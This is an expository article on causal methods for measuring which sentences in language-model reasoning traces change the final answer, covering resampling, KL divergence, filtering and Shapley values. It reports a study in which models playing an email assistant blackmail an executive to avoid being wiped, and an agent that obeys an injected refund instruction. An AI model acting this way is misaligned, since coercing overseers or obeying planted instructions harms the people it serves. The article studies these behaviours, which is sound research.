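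Holding a few labels fixed doesn't offer the same protection. If a researcher records the plan and the check but not the expression, the g-formula has nothing to sum over and returns the crude rates. Recording "clean" or "messy" is enough in the original example, because nothing else influences the check. It is also enough in the version with easy and hard problems, where the g-formula gives 0.40 even without a record of difficulty, while adjustment gave about 0.17.

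But suppose that hard problems also make the model check more often, whether its expression is clean or messy. Let the chance of a check be 0.1 on easy problems and 0.3 on hard ones after a clean expression, and 0.7 and 0.9 after a messy one. The true joint effect is still 0.40, but the g-formula applied to the labelled traces now gives 0.32. This error can't be detected from the labels alone. Using a written summary of the prefix carries the same risk, since two passages with the same summary may differ in a detail that affects both the next step and the answer.

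**Positivity** means that each treatment being compared could have occurred after every history that might arise. If the model always checked its work after a messy expression, two rows of the table would be empty, and filling them in would require further assumptions.

A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle it could write any step after any prefix. But the software often removes the least likely tokens before each draw, and a step that needs a removed token can't occur. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen figure and discards the rest. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide to reasoning in its Claude models, recent models have a default top-p setting of 0.99 and accept no other value.

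An insertion experiment can hide this problem. In recorded data, an impossible step shows up as an empty row, but a model will continue from almost any text an experimenter inserts. The resulting estimate correctly measures what happens when that text is inserted, but it has little bearing on how the model's own reasoning works if the model would never have written the text itself.

### When the visible text is not the whole prefix

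The argument for exchangeability requires the actual reasoning, which several large providers no longer show. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed six providers in March 2026 and found that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral returned raw reasoning, while OpenAI and Google returned only summaries. It also listed Claude Opus 4 as returning raw reasoning to developers, but AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* says that Claude 4 models return a summary. According to AWS, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning.

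OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation says that the company doesn't expose raw reasoning tokens, and Google's *Gemini thinking* documentation says that its interface returns only summaries. Anthropic says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that a different model writes the summary. Requests to its recent models also fail if the user has written the beginning of the reply. An outside researcher therefore can't read a step of Claude's reasoning, change it, or restart from the changed version.

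A narrower experiment is still possible. All three companies return the hidden reasoning in encrypted form so that a developer can send it back for the model to use again. Suppose Claude reasons and then calls a web search tool. A researcher could send back the same encrypted reasoning many times, each time with one of two search results, and compare the answers. The full prefix would be the same in both groups even though the researcher couldn't read it. This should give a sound estimate of the effect of the search result, but not of any sentence inside the encrypted reasoning.

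To experiment on individual sentences, outside researchers need a model they can run themselves, such as DeepSeek-R1 or a Qwen3 model, whose weights anyone can download. Companies can run the same experiments on their own models. Results from open models may not carry over to the closed models that most people use.

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing text. In the systems that *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines, each reasoning step is a vector, a long list of numbers that the model feeds back into itself. These vectors can influence both the next step and the answer, so they are hidden confounders if we record only the text. We can fix this by counting them as part of the prefix. The paper does this by overwriting one vector and letting the model recompute all the later ones, which is the same forward simulation applied to vectors instead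 of text.

Positivity is harder to satisfy there. If the model computes each vector without randomness, only one vector can follow a given history, so the model couldn't have produced any replacement at that point.

Agents that use outside tools raise a different problem, because a tool can have a state that the transcript doesn't record. Suppose a coding agent repairs a file at step 8 and runs the tests at step 10. A researcher restarts the agent from step 7 to see what happens without the decision to repair the file, but the repaired file is still on the disk. The tests pass either way, so the decision appears to have had no effect. To avoid this, the researcher needs a copy of the whole environment from step 7, which may not exist for a live website or a shared database. *Project Ariadne* treats an agent's answer as a function of the query, the reasoning trace and the model's parameters.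 This is accurate only if the trace records everything relevant about the tools or the rerun restores it.

### How many continuations to sample

With n continuations and a true success rate of p, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. For 100 continuations at a rate near one half:

- One arm: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05
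- Difference between two arms: √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07

A 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore extends about 0.14 either way. That is precise enough to detect the joint effect of 0.40 in the invented example, but many single sentences probably have much smaller effects. A true effect of 0.10 would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 390 continuations per arm, and cutting the standard error of the difference to 0.01 would take 5,000 per arm.

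Testing every sentence in a trace requires generating many tokens. For a trace of 100 sentences and 5,000 tokens, two arms of 100 continuations per sentence make 20,000 continuations. They average about 2,500 tokens each, so testing one trace takes about 50 million tokens.

Testing many sentences also produces false alarms. If none of the 100 sentences had any effect and the estimates were independent, about five differences would exceed 0.14 in size, and the largest would typically be around 0.19. A researcher who reports the sentence with the largest estimated effect should estimate that effect again with new samples, because the first estimate is probably too high.

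Using the model's probabilities can sometimes reduce the noise. Im and colleagues sample only the variables before the outcome, then average the model's probabilities for the outcome. In the invented example with a plan and a check, this means averaging values of 0.9 and 0.4 instead of ones and zeros. With 100 continuations, the standard error falls from 0.04 to 0.02, which would otherwise take four times as many continuations. The gain is much smaller when the reasoning has already settled the answer, because the probabilities are then close to 0 or 1.

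These figures apply to a single prefix. A thousand continuations of the triangle trace would give a precise estimate of the effect of "c = 13 cm" at that point, but no information about other problems. The number of different problems also matters for a claim about self-checks in general, so a researcher with a fixed budget will often get a better estimate from 50 continuations on each of 40 problems than from 1,000 on each of two.

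## Resampling one sentence at a time

A researcher can repeat the forward simulation at every point in a trace to find the words that changed the answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this token by token with GPT-3.5. At each token of a finished reply, they took every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. One question required knowing which American actress was born on June 19, 1972. Until the 34th token, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", and the most likely answer abruptly became Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. The share of replies with at least one abrupt change like this ranged from zero on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task that required joining the last letters of names.

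Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, moved from tokens to sentences, which are easier to read as steps in an argument. For each sentence in a trace, they:

1. cut the trace just before the sentence and sampled 100 continuations, each of which opens with a replacement for it;
2. cut the trace just after the sentence and sampled another 100 continuations;
3. discarded every continuation whose replacement sentence meant nearly the same as the original;
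4. compared the final answers of the remaining replacements with the final answers that followed the original sentence.

They measured closeness in meaning with an embedding model, which converts a sentence into a list of numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sentences' lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They kept a replacement only if its similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median in their data, so the filter discarded about half of the replacements. They call the result from the remaining replacements the sentence's counterfactual importance.

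### Comparing two sets of answers

Bogdan and colleagues compare the answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If P(y) is the share of continuations that reach answer y without the original sentence, and Q(y) is the share that reach it with the sentence, then:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

The sum is over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q usually changes its value.

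Because the divergence is never negative, it doesn't show whether a sentence helps or harms. In the invented maths example, a plan raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.512 to 0.664. If we count answers only as correct or incorrect and use natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.049. A sentence that lowered the chance from 0.664 to 0.512 would score 0.047. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* adds that the divergence can grow when probability moves between two wrong answers, even if the chance of the answer under study stays the same.

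Sampling noise also inflates the estimate. Even if a sentence has no effect, two samples of answers will differ by chance, and any difference makes the divergence positive. With k possible answers and samples of n and m continuations, the estimate for a sentence with no effect averages about:

½ × (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With two samples of 100, noise alone adds 0.01 to the score when there are two possible answers and 0.09 when there are ten. So on a problem with many plausible wrong answers, a sentence with no effect could score almost twice the plan's true score of 0.049. Discarding similar replacements shrinks one of the samples, which adds more noise.

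Rare answers cause a worse problem. Suppose 5 of 100 continuations without the sentence give some answer, and none of the 100 with the sentence do. Then Q(y) is zero for that answer, and the estimated divergence is infinite. In *Estimation of KL Divergence*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) avoid this by adding a constant to every count in Q, but the result can depend heavily on the constant. If there is only one other possible answer, adding 1 to each count gives a divergence of 0.04, while adding 0.01 gives 0.26. They also prove that no estimator has a bounded worst-case error over all pairs of distributions, because an answer that is almost too rare to sample can add a great deal to the divergence.

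When only one answer is of interest, subtracting one success rate from the other is simpler. The sign of the difference shows whether the sentence made that answer more or less likely, and noise is as likely to lower the difference as to raise it. Macar and colleagues used this signed difference for the yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses it throughout. KL divergence is more useful when a sentence might shift the model among many answers and none is of special interest.

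### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. The analysis left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, since nothing written there could change the answer much.

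GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Plans had high counterfactual importance, as did expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"). Recalled facts and calculations scored lower, although calculations were the most common type, at 33% of sentences. Bogdan and colleagues count self-checks, which verify an earlier result, separately from backtracking, which doubts one. Self-checks also scored low, so the result for backtracking doesn't extend to every kind of review.

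Sentence 13 of one trace is an example of an important sentence. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model switches to a plan to convert the number to decimal first. Most continuations then get the remaining arithmetic right.

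The same continuations can also show how one sentence affects a later one. The researcher records whether a sentence close in meaning to the later one appears, instead of recording the answer. In a problem about printed page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place made the sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely. Stating the total number of 4s made a later recheck of the hundreds place 22 points less likely. Bogdan and colleagues found that these effects correlate weakly with measurements based on the model's attention.

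Bogdan and colleagues used a small sample of ten problems, which they chose because the model's answers varied. Noise in KL divergence probably doesn't explain the gap between plans and calculations, since calculations had fewer dissimilar replacements, so noise should have inflated their scores more. But noise is also greater when many different answers are still possible, which makes comparisons between early and late sentences less reliable.

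The ranking has held up only partly in other models. Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the same ten problems and got a similar pattern. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested smaller Qwen3 models on problems from several maths benchmarks, and counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of the trace's final answer by more than 0.1. In correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the types most often consequential were expressions of uncertainty and calculations with the reasoning mode on, and expressions of uncertainty and self-checks with it off. Expressions of uncertainty thus scored highly in both studies, but planning didn't stand out in the second. Only 1.8% of steps were consequential with the reasoning mode off, and about 0.5% with it on.

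Macar and colleagues applied the method to four larger models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, in a test scenario where a model may resort to blackmail. For each model, they took 20 traces and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. They found that all types of sentence had roughly equal counterfactual importance. They suspect the measure misses some effects because models often restate an idea when the sentence that first expressed it is removed. The blackmail scenario is also very different from maths, so the change of task may matter as much as the change of model.

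### Why forced answers give a different ranking

Bogdan and colleagues also tried an older measure, which they call forced-answer importance. They stopped the model after each sentence, added words that made it give a final answer immediately, and repeated this 100 times. A sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of forced answers just before and just after it. By this measure, calculations mattered most.

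Resampling lets the model carry on as usual, while forcing an answer removes all the later reasoning, so a plan can't help much because the model has no chance to carry it out. When Bogdan and colleagues forced answers in the trace about binary digits, the answers were all wrong because the model hadn't yet done the conversion, so the method didn't detect the importance of sentence 13 at all.

Calculations, by contrast, look more important with forced answers than with resampling. In the triangle trace, a model forced to answer before "c = 13 cm" has to work out the square root and the sum without writing anything down. After that sentence, it only has to add three numbers, so its forced answers improve. With resampling, a model that doesn't write "c = 13 cm" at that point will usually write it a sentence or two later, and the answer stays the same.

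In the invented example, suppose that a missing expression is as bad for the answer as a messy one. If the model is forced to answer right after the point where the plan appears, its success rate is then 0.2 with or without the plan, so the plan has no measured effect. Replacing a messy expression with a clean one raises the forced success rate from 0.2 to 0.7, an effect of 0.50. If the model can continue reasoning before it answers, the plan has an effect of 0.15, and the expression's effect falls to 0.38 because the model checks messy expressions more often.

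Forced answers are therefore a good measure of what the model can answer from the text so far, but a poor guide to which sentences determine the direction of the reasoning. Their great advantage is that they take little compute, since the model writes only a few tokens each time. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measure the model's answer probabilities at the end of each step. They found that the preferred answer usually changes from a passing guess to a stable, confident choice well before the reasoning ends, often within a single step. Stopping the model at that point shortened its reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the text after that point seldom changes the answer, but it doesn't show which earlier sentences led the model to that answer.

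### The g-formula with the model's usual behaviour afterwards

Resampling a sentence is a direct use of the g-formula. Let h be the prefix, s the sentence and r everything the model writes between the sentence and the answer. The success rate after the sentence is:

P(correct | h, do(s)) = Σ P(r | h, s) × P(correct | h, s, r)

The formula leaves out only the probability of s itself, so comparing success rates gives the sentence's total effect, including everything the model does in response to it.

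For the plan in the invented example, that response includes the self-checks. With a plan, 80% of expressions are clean and the model checks its work 32% of the time. Without one, 40% are clean and the model checks 56% of the time:

- Plan: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.664
- No plan: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.512

The difference is 0.152, because cleaner expressions add 0.200 and fewer self-checks subtract 0.048. Resampling measures the plan's effect when the model can still detect and correct messy expressions.

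A sentence's importance therefore depends on how well the model recovers from its absence. If further training taught the model to check every messy expression and no clean ones, the plan would produce as many clean expressions as before, but its measured effect would fall to 0.12.

For the same reason, it matters which model writes the continuations. Math-Shepherd, which scores the steps of solutions used in training, also samples continuations from each step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that Math-Shepherd samples only eight per step and uses a different model from the one that wrote the solution. The scores then describe how useful a step is to the second model, which may need steps that the original model could do without.

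### Choosing what replaces the sentence

Discarding some of the continuations doesn't cause the selection error described earlier, in which keeping only certain traces creates false links, because the filter depends only on the replacement sentence. With the prefix fixed, the continuations that happen to open with a given replacement are just like those an experimenter would get by inserting it. The filter changes which replacements go into the average without changing the effect of each one.

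Filtering the continuations by anything that comes after the resampled sentence would be a mistake. Without a plan, the invented model is correct 51.2% of the time. If we kept only the continuations in which it later checks its work, that figure would fall to 47.1%, even though every check helps, because most of those continuations would have messy expressions.

The filter does change the quantity being measured. Half of all traces in the invented example have a plan, so the model's overall success rate is 0.588. Without a filter, half of the "replacements" for the plan would themselves be plans, and the measured effect would be 0.664 − 0.588 = 0.076, which is half of 0.152. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* proves the general rule:

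unfiltered effect = (1 − p) × filtered effect

Here p is the probability that the model writes the same step again. If p is 0.95, a step that makes a difference of 0.40 has an unfiltered effect of only 0.02.

The unfiltered effect measures how much a particular sentence changed the model's chance of answering correctly. A step that the model would have written anyway changes that chance very little, even if the answer depends on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the example of a strong model working through a logical expression, where each intermediate result is necessary but the model gets it right every time. Unlike filtered effects and KL divergences, the unfiltered effects in a trace sum to the total change in the chance of success. For example, in a trace with a plan, a clean expression, no check and a correct answer, the chance goes from 0.588 to 0.664, 0.74, 0.70 and finally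 1, and the four effects sum to 0.412.

The filtered effect is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a step mattered, but harder to estimate for steps the model almost always writes. If p is 0.95, only about five of 100 continuations pass the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten dissimilar replacements remain.

The scores also depend on how "dissimilar" is defined. An embedding model will probably rate "c = 13 cm" and "c = 16 cm" as nearly identical, since they differ by one digit. The filter would then discard the wrong length, the most damaging replacement, and keep harmless ones such as a remark about units. This could partly explain why calculations scored low in *Thought Anchors* and higher in the unfiltered Qwen3 results, though nobody seems to have tested it. A researcher could instead compare a correct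 calculation with a specific wrong one, but this would measure the harm from that error rather than the effect of the alternatives the model would normally write.

### The cost, and ways to reduce it

At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations for one arm of the comparison. The other arm needs almost no additional continuations, because those that start just after sentence 12 also start just before sentence 13. At about 2,100 tokens per continuation, one trace takes about 30 million tokens, and all 20 traces take about 600 million.

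Sharing continuations in this way links the errors of neighbouring sentences. If the estimated success rate between sentences 12 and 13 is too high by chance, sentence 12 will look more helpful than it is and sentence 13 less helpful. A sharp rise in the estimated rate followed immediately by a sharp fall is therefore often noise.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, confirmed that most of the small movements in these curves are noise. They generated 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions and found that the error shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, as expected for independent samples. With enough continuations, the curves became smooth apart from a few sudden jumps. This suggests that researchers can use fewer continuations if they detect the jumps and average neighbouring positions between them. When the team resampled a reasoning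 model sentence by sentence, five continuations per sentence with this smoothing were about as accurate as 25 without it, and 30 were about as accurate as 93. At 100 continuations, smoothing barely improved accuracy. It was also slightly worse than the raw data around the largest jumps, which are usually of most interest.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* pools neighbouring steps in a similar way. With 50 continuations per step, a single comparison can reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 or more. When the researchers split their data in half, only 10% to 36% of the steps picked out by tests of individual steps in one half passed again in the other, compared with 97% to 99% with pooling. But pooling assumes that the success rate stays level between jumps. In simulations where the rate climbed gradually over five steps, the method wrongly credited a single step 81% of the time. The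 researchers estimate that such climbs occur in only a small minority of real traces.

Macar and colleagues instead spread their continuations over many traces. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces and sampled just one continuation from each sentence. They grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning and averaged the effects within each cluster. This gives a good estimate of the average effect of a kind of remark, such as calling the candidate overqualified, but almost no information about the effect of one sentence in one trace.

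Having a language model read the trace and pick out the important steps would take even less compute, but it can't yet replace resampling. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested this approach, and the best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allows. Training helped a lot on traces with wrong answers, but much less on traces with correct ones.

Capping the length of continuations also saves money, but it can create false turning points. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut traces from two small models at various points and allowed 1,024 tokens of further reasoning. Some traces appeared to switch from failure to success midway. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the trace. The later text had mostly shortened the remaining work until it fit within the limit.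 Bulut then compared each cut trace with fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 problem-model pairs met the study's criteria for earlier reasoning that was clearly more useful than a fresh start.

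## When steps repeat or replace one another

Resampling removes a sentence from a trace, but the model can still write the same idea a little later, as it usually does with "c = 13 cm" in the triangle trace. The measured effect of the sentence is then close to zero, even if the model couldn't have reached the answer without working out that length.

Removing a step also has little effect on the answer when another part of the trace serves the same purpose. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted single steps from four models' solutions to competition maths problems and had a judge model produce an answer from the rest. At every level of difficulty, more than 90% of these deletions left the judge's answer unchanged. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) offers the explanation that a trace may contain several independent lines of reasoning that each lead to the answer, so removing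 one step can break at most one of them.

Removing several reasoning steps together may change a model's answer even if removing any one of them doesn't. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) took maths problems that five models couldn't solve without reasoning. They kept removing steps as long as the model still gave the right answer at least four times in five. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problem set.

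### Removing an idea until it stays away

Macar and colleagues devised two measures for ideas that come back. The first, resilience, is the number of times an idea returns before it stays away. To find it, they:

1. remove the sentence and let the model write a new continuation;
2. look for the sentence in that continuation that is closest in meaning to the original;
3. if the two are similar enough, move to the new sentence and resample from there;
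4. repeat until no close match appears or they reach a set limit.

The second measure, counterfactual++ importance, is the KL divergence used in ordinary resampling, but with a stricter filter. It uses only continuations in which nothing from the removed sentence's position onwards resembles that sentence.

They applied both to the blackmail scenario, with the same four models and 100 continuations per sentence as before. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex learns from its inbox that the company will wipe it at 5 pm, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge, is having an affair. All the original traces led to blackmail, and another language model judged whether each new response did too.

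Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about 1 to 4 rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans, such as emailing Kyle a threat to expose the affair, took more rounds to remove and had higher counterfactual++ importance. Macar and colleagues report the same for sentences that identify leverage over Kyle. Ordinary counterfactual importance had differed little among these types.

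Even the sentences that were easiest to remove often came back. If an idea returns with the same probability r after every removal, its average resilience is r / (1 − r), so scores of 1 to 4 correspond to return rates of 50% to 80%. After a single removal, half or more of the continuations would still contain something close to the original sentence, and ordinary resampling would mostly compare traces that all contain the idea.

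The effect of self-preservation sentences looks small. If half of the continuations ended in blackmail, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 would mean a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points, too small to detect for any one sentence with samples of 100. Inserting such sentences also barely changed the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements are rationalisations, but they call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation plays a part. That caution seems right, because the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt in every continuation, so the model could respond to the threat without writing about survival.

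### A strategy that lasts

Epidemiologists distinguish a treatment given once from a strategy sustained over time. *Instrumental Variable Analyses in Pharmacoepidemiology* illustrates the two with a single flu vaccination and with taking an antidepressant daily for six months or until a contraindication arises. Ordinary resampling is like the vaccination, because the experimenter changes one sentence and the model then behaves as usual. The rule "never write this idea" is a sustained strategy, because it also applies to every later sentence.

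The g-formula covers sustained strategies by replacing a factor at every step instead of at one. Let f(s | h) be the probability that the model writes sentence s after the prefix h, and let r(h) be the probability that its next sentence expresses the unwanted idea. The strategy replaces f with:

- q(s | h) = 0 if s expresses the idea
- q(s | h) = f(s | h) / (1 − r(h)) otherwise

So the experimenter lets the model write its next sentence and redraws that sentence only if it expresses the idea. *Long-term memory effects of an incremental blood pressure intervention* studies the same kind of rule in medicine, one that lowers a person's blood pressure only if it would otherwise be above a threshold.

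*Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* (Wen, Marcus and Young, 2023) describes an advantage of rules like these. A rule that everyone must take a drug fails the positivity requirement if some kinds of patient never take it. A rule that adjusts how often people already take the drug can avoid this, because it doesn't have to assign a treatment that never occurs. The rule against an idea likewise uses only sentences that the model would sometimes write. It fails only where r(h) is 1, meaning that the model is certain to express the idea next.

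### Enforcing absence or selecting for it

An experimenter could instead generate many continuations and keep only those in which the idea happens not to return. This can give a very different answer, even though the two methods seem equivalent.

Suppose that once a sentence is gone, half of the continuations take a hard route to the answer and half take an easy one. On the hard route, the idea returns 90% of the time, and the model is correct 20% of the time without it. On the easy route, the idea returns 10% of the time, and the model is correct 80% of the time without it. Enforcing absence leaves the mix of routes alone. Selecting keeps only a tenth of the hard continuations but nine-tenths of the easy ones, so 90% of what remains is easy:

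- Enforcing: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50
- Selecting: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74

If the model is correct 80% of the time with the original sentence, the idea's estimated effect is 0.30 with enforcing and 0.06 with selecting. The model restates the idea mostly when the correct answer depends on it, so selecting discards the continuations in which omitting the idea would have reduced accuracy the most.

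Clinical trials have the same problem when patients stop taking their assigned drug. A per-protocol analysis ignores what happens to patients after they depart from the plan. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* that this biases the result if sicker patients are more likely to depart. The remedy is to give more weight to the remaining patients who resemble those who left. In the example above, each surviving hard continuation would count 10 times and each easy one about 1.1 times, which brings 0.74 back to 0.50. In simulated trials, Xuan and colleagues found that weighting did better than the per-protocol analysis in most scenarios, except for an unusual case in which two biases cancelled out.

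An experimenter trying to enforce an idea's absence can select by accident. This happens if, whenever the idea returns, they discard the whole continuation and start again from the removed sentence until they get one without the idea. Such continuations come mostly from the easy route, so the result is still 0.74, however many attempts they make. To enforce absence, the experimenter has to keep the text up to the point where the idea returned and resample from there.

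The procedure in the appendix to *Thought Branches* mostly does this, because Macar and colleagues move to the sentence where the idea returns before they resample. Some selection remains, because counterfactual++ importance leaves out any trace that still contains the idea when the loop reaches its limit. The loop also jumps to the most similar match instead of the first one, so an earlier, weaker match can stay in the text and disqualify the trace.

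How much this matters depends on how many new attempts are allowed. In the example, if each new attempt restates the idea at the same rate as before, the result is 0.74 with one attempt, 0.63 with five, 0.56 with ten and 0.52 with twenty.

The remaining selection should most affect ideas that are hard to remove, which in the blackmail scenario are the plans. Continuations that never return to a plan to threaten Kyle may be those where the model had already turned to something milder, such as an appeal to the board. Enforcing the plan's absence wouldn't fix a second problem. A model can hardly write a threatening email without writing something that resembles a plan to threaten, so forbidding the plan comes close to forbidding the outcome. Both problems would raise the scores of planning sentences, so the gap between plans and self-preservation is probably smaller than it looks.

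### Two sentences that do the same job

Keeping one idea out of a trace doesn't measure its effect when a different idea in the trace can also lead to the answer. Suppose a trace contains two sentences, each expressing one of these ideas, and either sentence is enough to raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.9. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other is still there, but removing both lowers the chance to 0.2. Tests that remove one sentence at a time would therefore give each sentence an effect of zero.

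The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, gives each sentence 0.35. It adds the sentences in every possible order, records how much the success rate changes when each one arrives, and averages over the orders. Here, whichever sentence arrives first adds 0.7 and the other adds nothing. In general, if N is a set of n steps and v(S) is the success rate when only the steps in S are present, the Shapley value of step i is:

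φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of steps that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of steps in S.

*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) lists four properties that only this rule combines. The values add up to the total effect of all the steps, interchangeable steps get equal values, a step that never changes the result gets zero, and if two results are added together, each step's value for the sum is the sum of its values for the two results. The rule doesn't specify what counts as removing a step. An experimenter might delete the step or let the model write something else in its place, and the two methods will give different values.

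Equal shares can hide an important difference. Compare the two interchangeable sentences with a pair in which the model needs both:

| | Neither | One | Both | Effect of removing one | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.7 |
| Both are needed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 | +0.7 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but preventing the answer requires removing both sentences in the first case and either one in the second. The last column distinguishes the cases by taking the success rate with both sentences, minus the rates with each sentence alone, plus the rate with neither. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, averages the same quantity over different sets of other inputs and treats a negative value as a sign that the inputs are redundant or that one suppresses the other.

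Shapley values also differ from total effects when one step works through another. In the invented maths example, the experimenter can fix the plan, the clean expression, both or neither, and the model redraws whatever is not fixed. The success rate is 0.588 with neither fixed, 0.664 with only the plan fixed, and 0.74 with the expression fixed, whether or not the plan is fixed too. Fixing the plan adds 0.076 if it is done first and nothing if it is done second, so the plan's Shapley value is the average, 0.038. The expression's is 0.114. Half of the plan's unfiltered effect is credited to the expression, because the plan works by improving the expression, and in half of the orders the experimenter has already fixed the expression.

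Exact Shapley values require a success rate for every subset of steps. A trace of 144 sentences has about 2 × 10^43 subsets, which is too many to test. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which computes Shapley values for parts of a chain of thought, reduces the number by treating whole mathematical expressions as the units and testing only a sample of the subsets. Exact calculation is feasible with a handful of units. *SkillShapley* (2026) calculated exact values for blocks of an agent's written instructions and found that performance fell fastest when the highest-ranked blocks were deleted first.

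### Sharing the blame for an agent's failure

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimates which step made an agent fail by sampling orderings of the steps instead of trying every subset. In Shah's main example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, pays it and sends a polite closing message. The payment in the third step does the damage, but the agent made its mistake in the second step, when it decided on the refund.

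To test one step, Shah keeps everything before it, resamples the step and everything after it, and compares the new failure rate with the original run. An irrelevant early step can then look important, because resampling it also resamples the later step that went wrong. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. That choice depends partly on the number of reruns, since more of them narrow the intervals and can shift the blame to a later step with a tiny effect. *Thought Anchors* avoids the problem by comparing continuations from just before a step with continuations from just after it, so that both sets resample the later steps.

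For the Shapley values, v(S) is the failure rate when the agent repeats its original actions at the steps in S and chooses again at the others. Shah draws a random order of the steps, adds them to S one at a time, and then does the same in reverse order. With two steps, one such pair covers every possible order.

Shah checked the method on a simulated agent that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so the original choices raise the failure rate from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 0.91. The exact Shapley values are 0.455 for each of these steps and zero for a third, irrelevant one, and the method estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about zero. The single-step test counts part of the effect twice. It gives 0.91 for redrawing from the first step onward and 0.70 for redrawing from the second onward, which add up to 1.61.

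This shows that the estimator's arithmetic is correct when both steps are needed. However, Shah's checks against known answers all use simulated agents. With a real agent, the experimenter may have to force unnatural behavior to keep a late action fixed after redrawing an early one, for example by making the agent issue a refund on an order it never looked up. The failure rate after such a history is a legitimate causal quantity, but it has little to do with how the agent normally fails.

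### Necessary steps and sufficient ones

The two pairs of sentences in the table also differ in a way that has names in everyday logic. When either sentence is enough, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. When the model needs both, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Since a language model's answers vary from run to run, these become probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a run with the step and a correct answer would have ended wrongly without the step.
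- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a run without the step and with a wrong answer would have ended correctly with it.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, is the chance that a run would end correctly with the step and wrongly without it.

PNS depends on two versions of the same run, but an experimenter normally sees only one. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* gives two cases in which PNS can still be calculated. If replacing a step with a corrupted one never turns a wrong answer into a right one, PNS equals the total effect, which is the success rate with the original step minus the rate with the replacement. If the original chain always produces the right answer, the first assumption isn't needed, and PNS is one minus the success rate with the replacement.

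The paper uses the second result to prune reasoning. The procedure has to know the correct answer in advance, and it first checks that a chain leads to that answer. It then replaces each step in turn, samples several continuations, and drops the step if they do well enough without it. On GSM-8k, a set of school maths problems, this cut solutions by Qwen-2.5-72B from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on average, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On AIME competition problems, it cut solutions only from 12.5 steps to 12.3.

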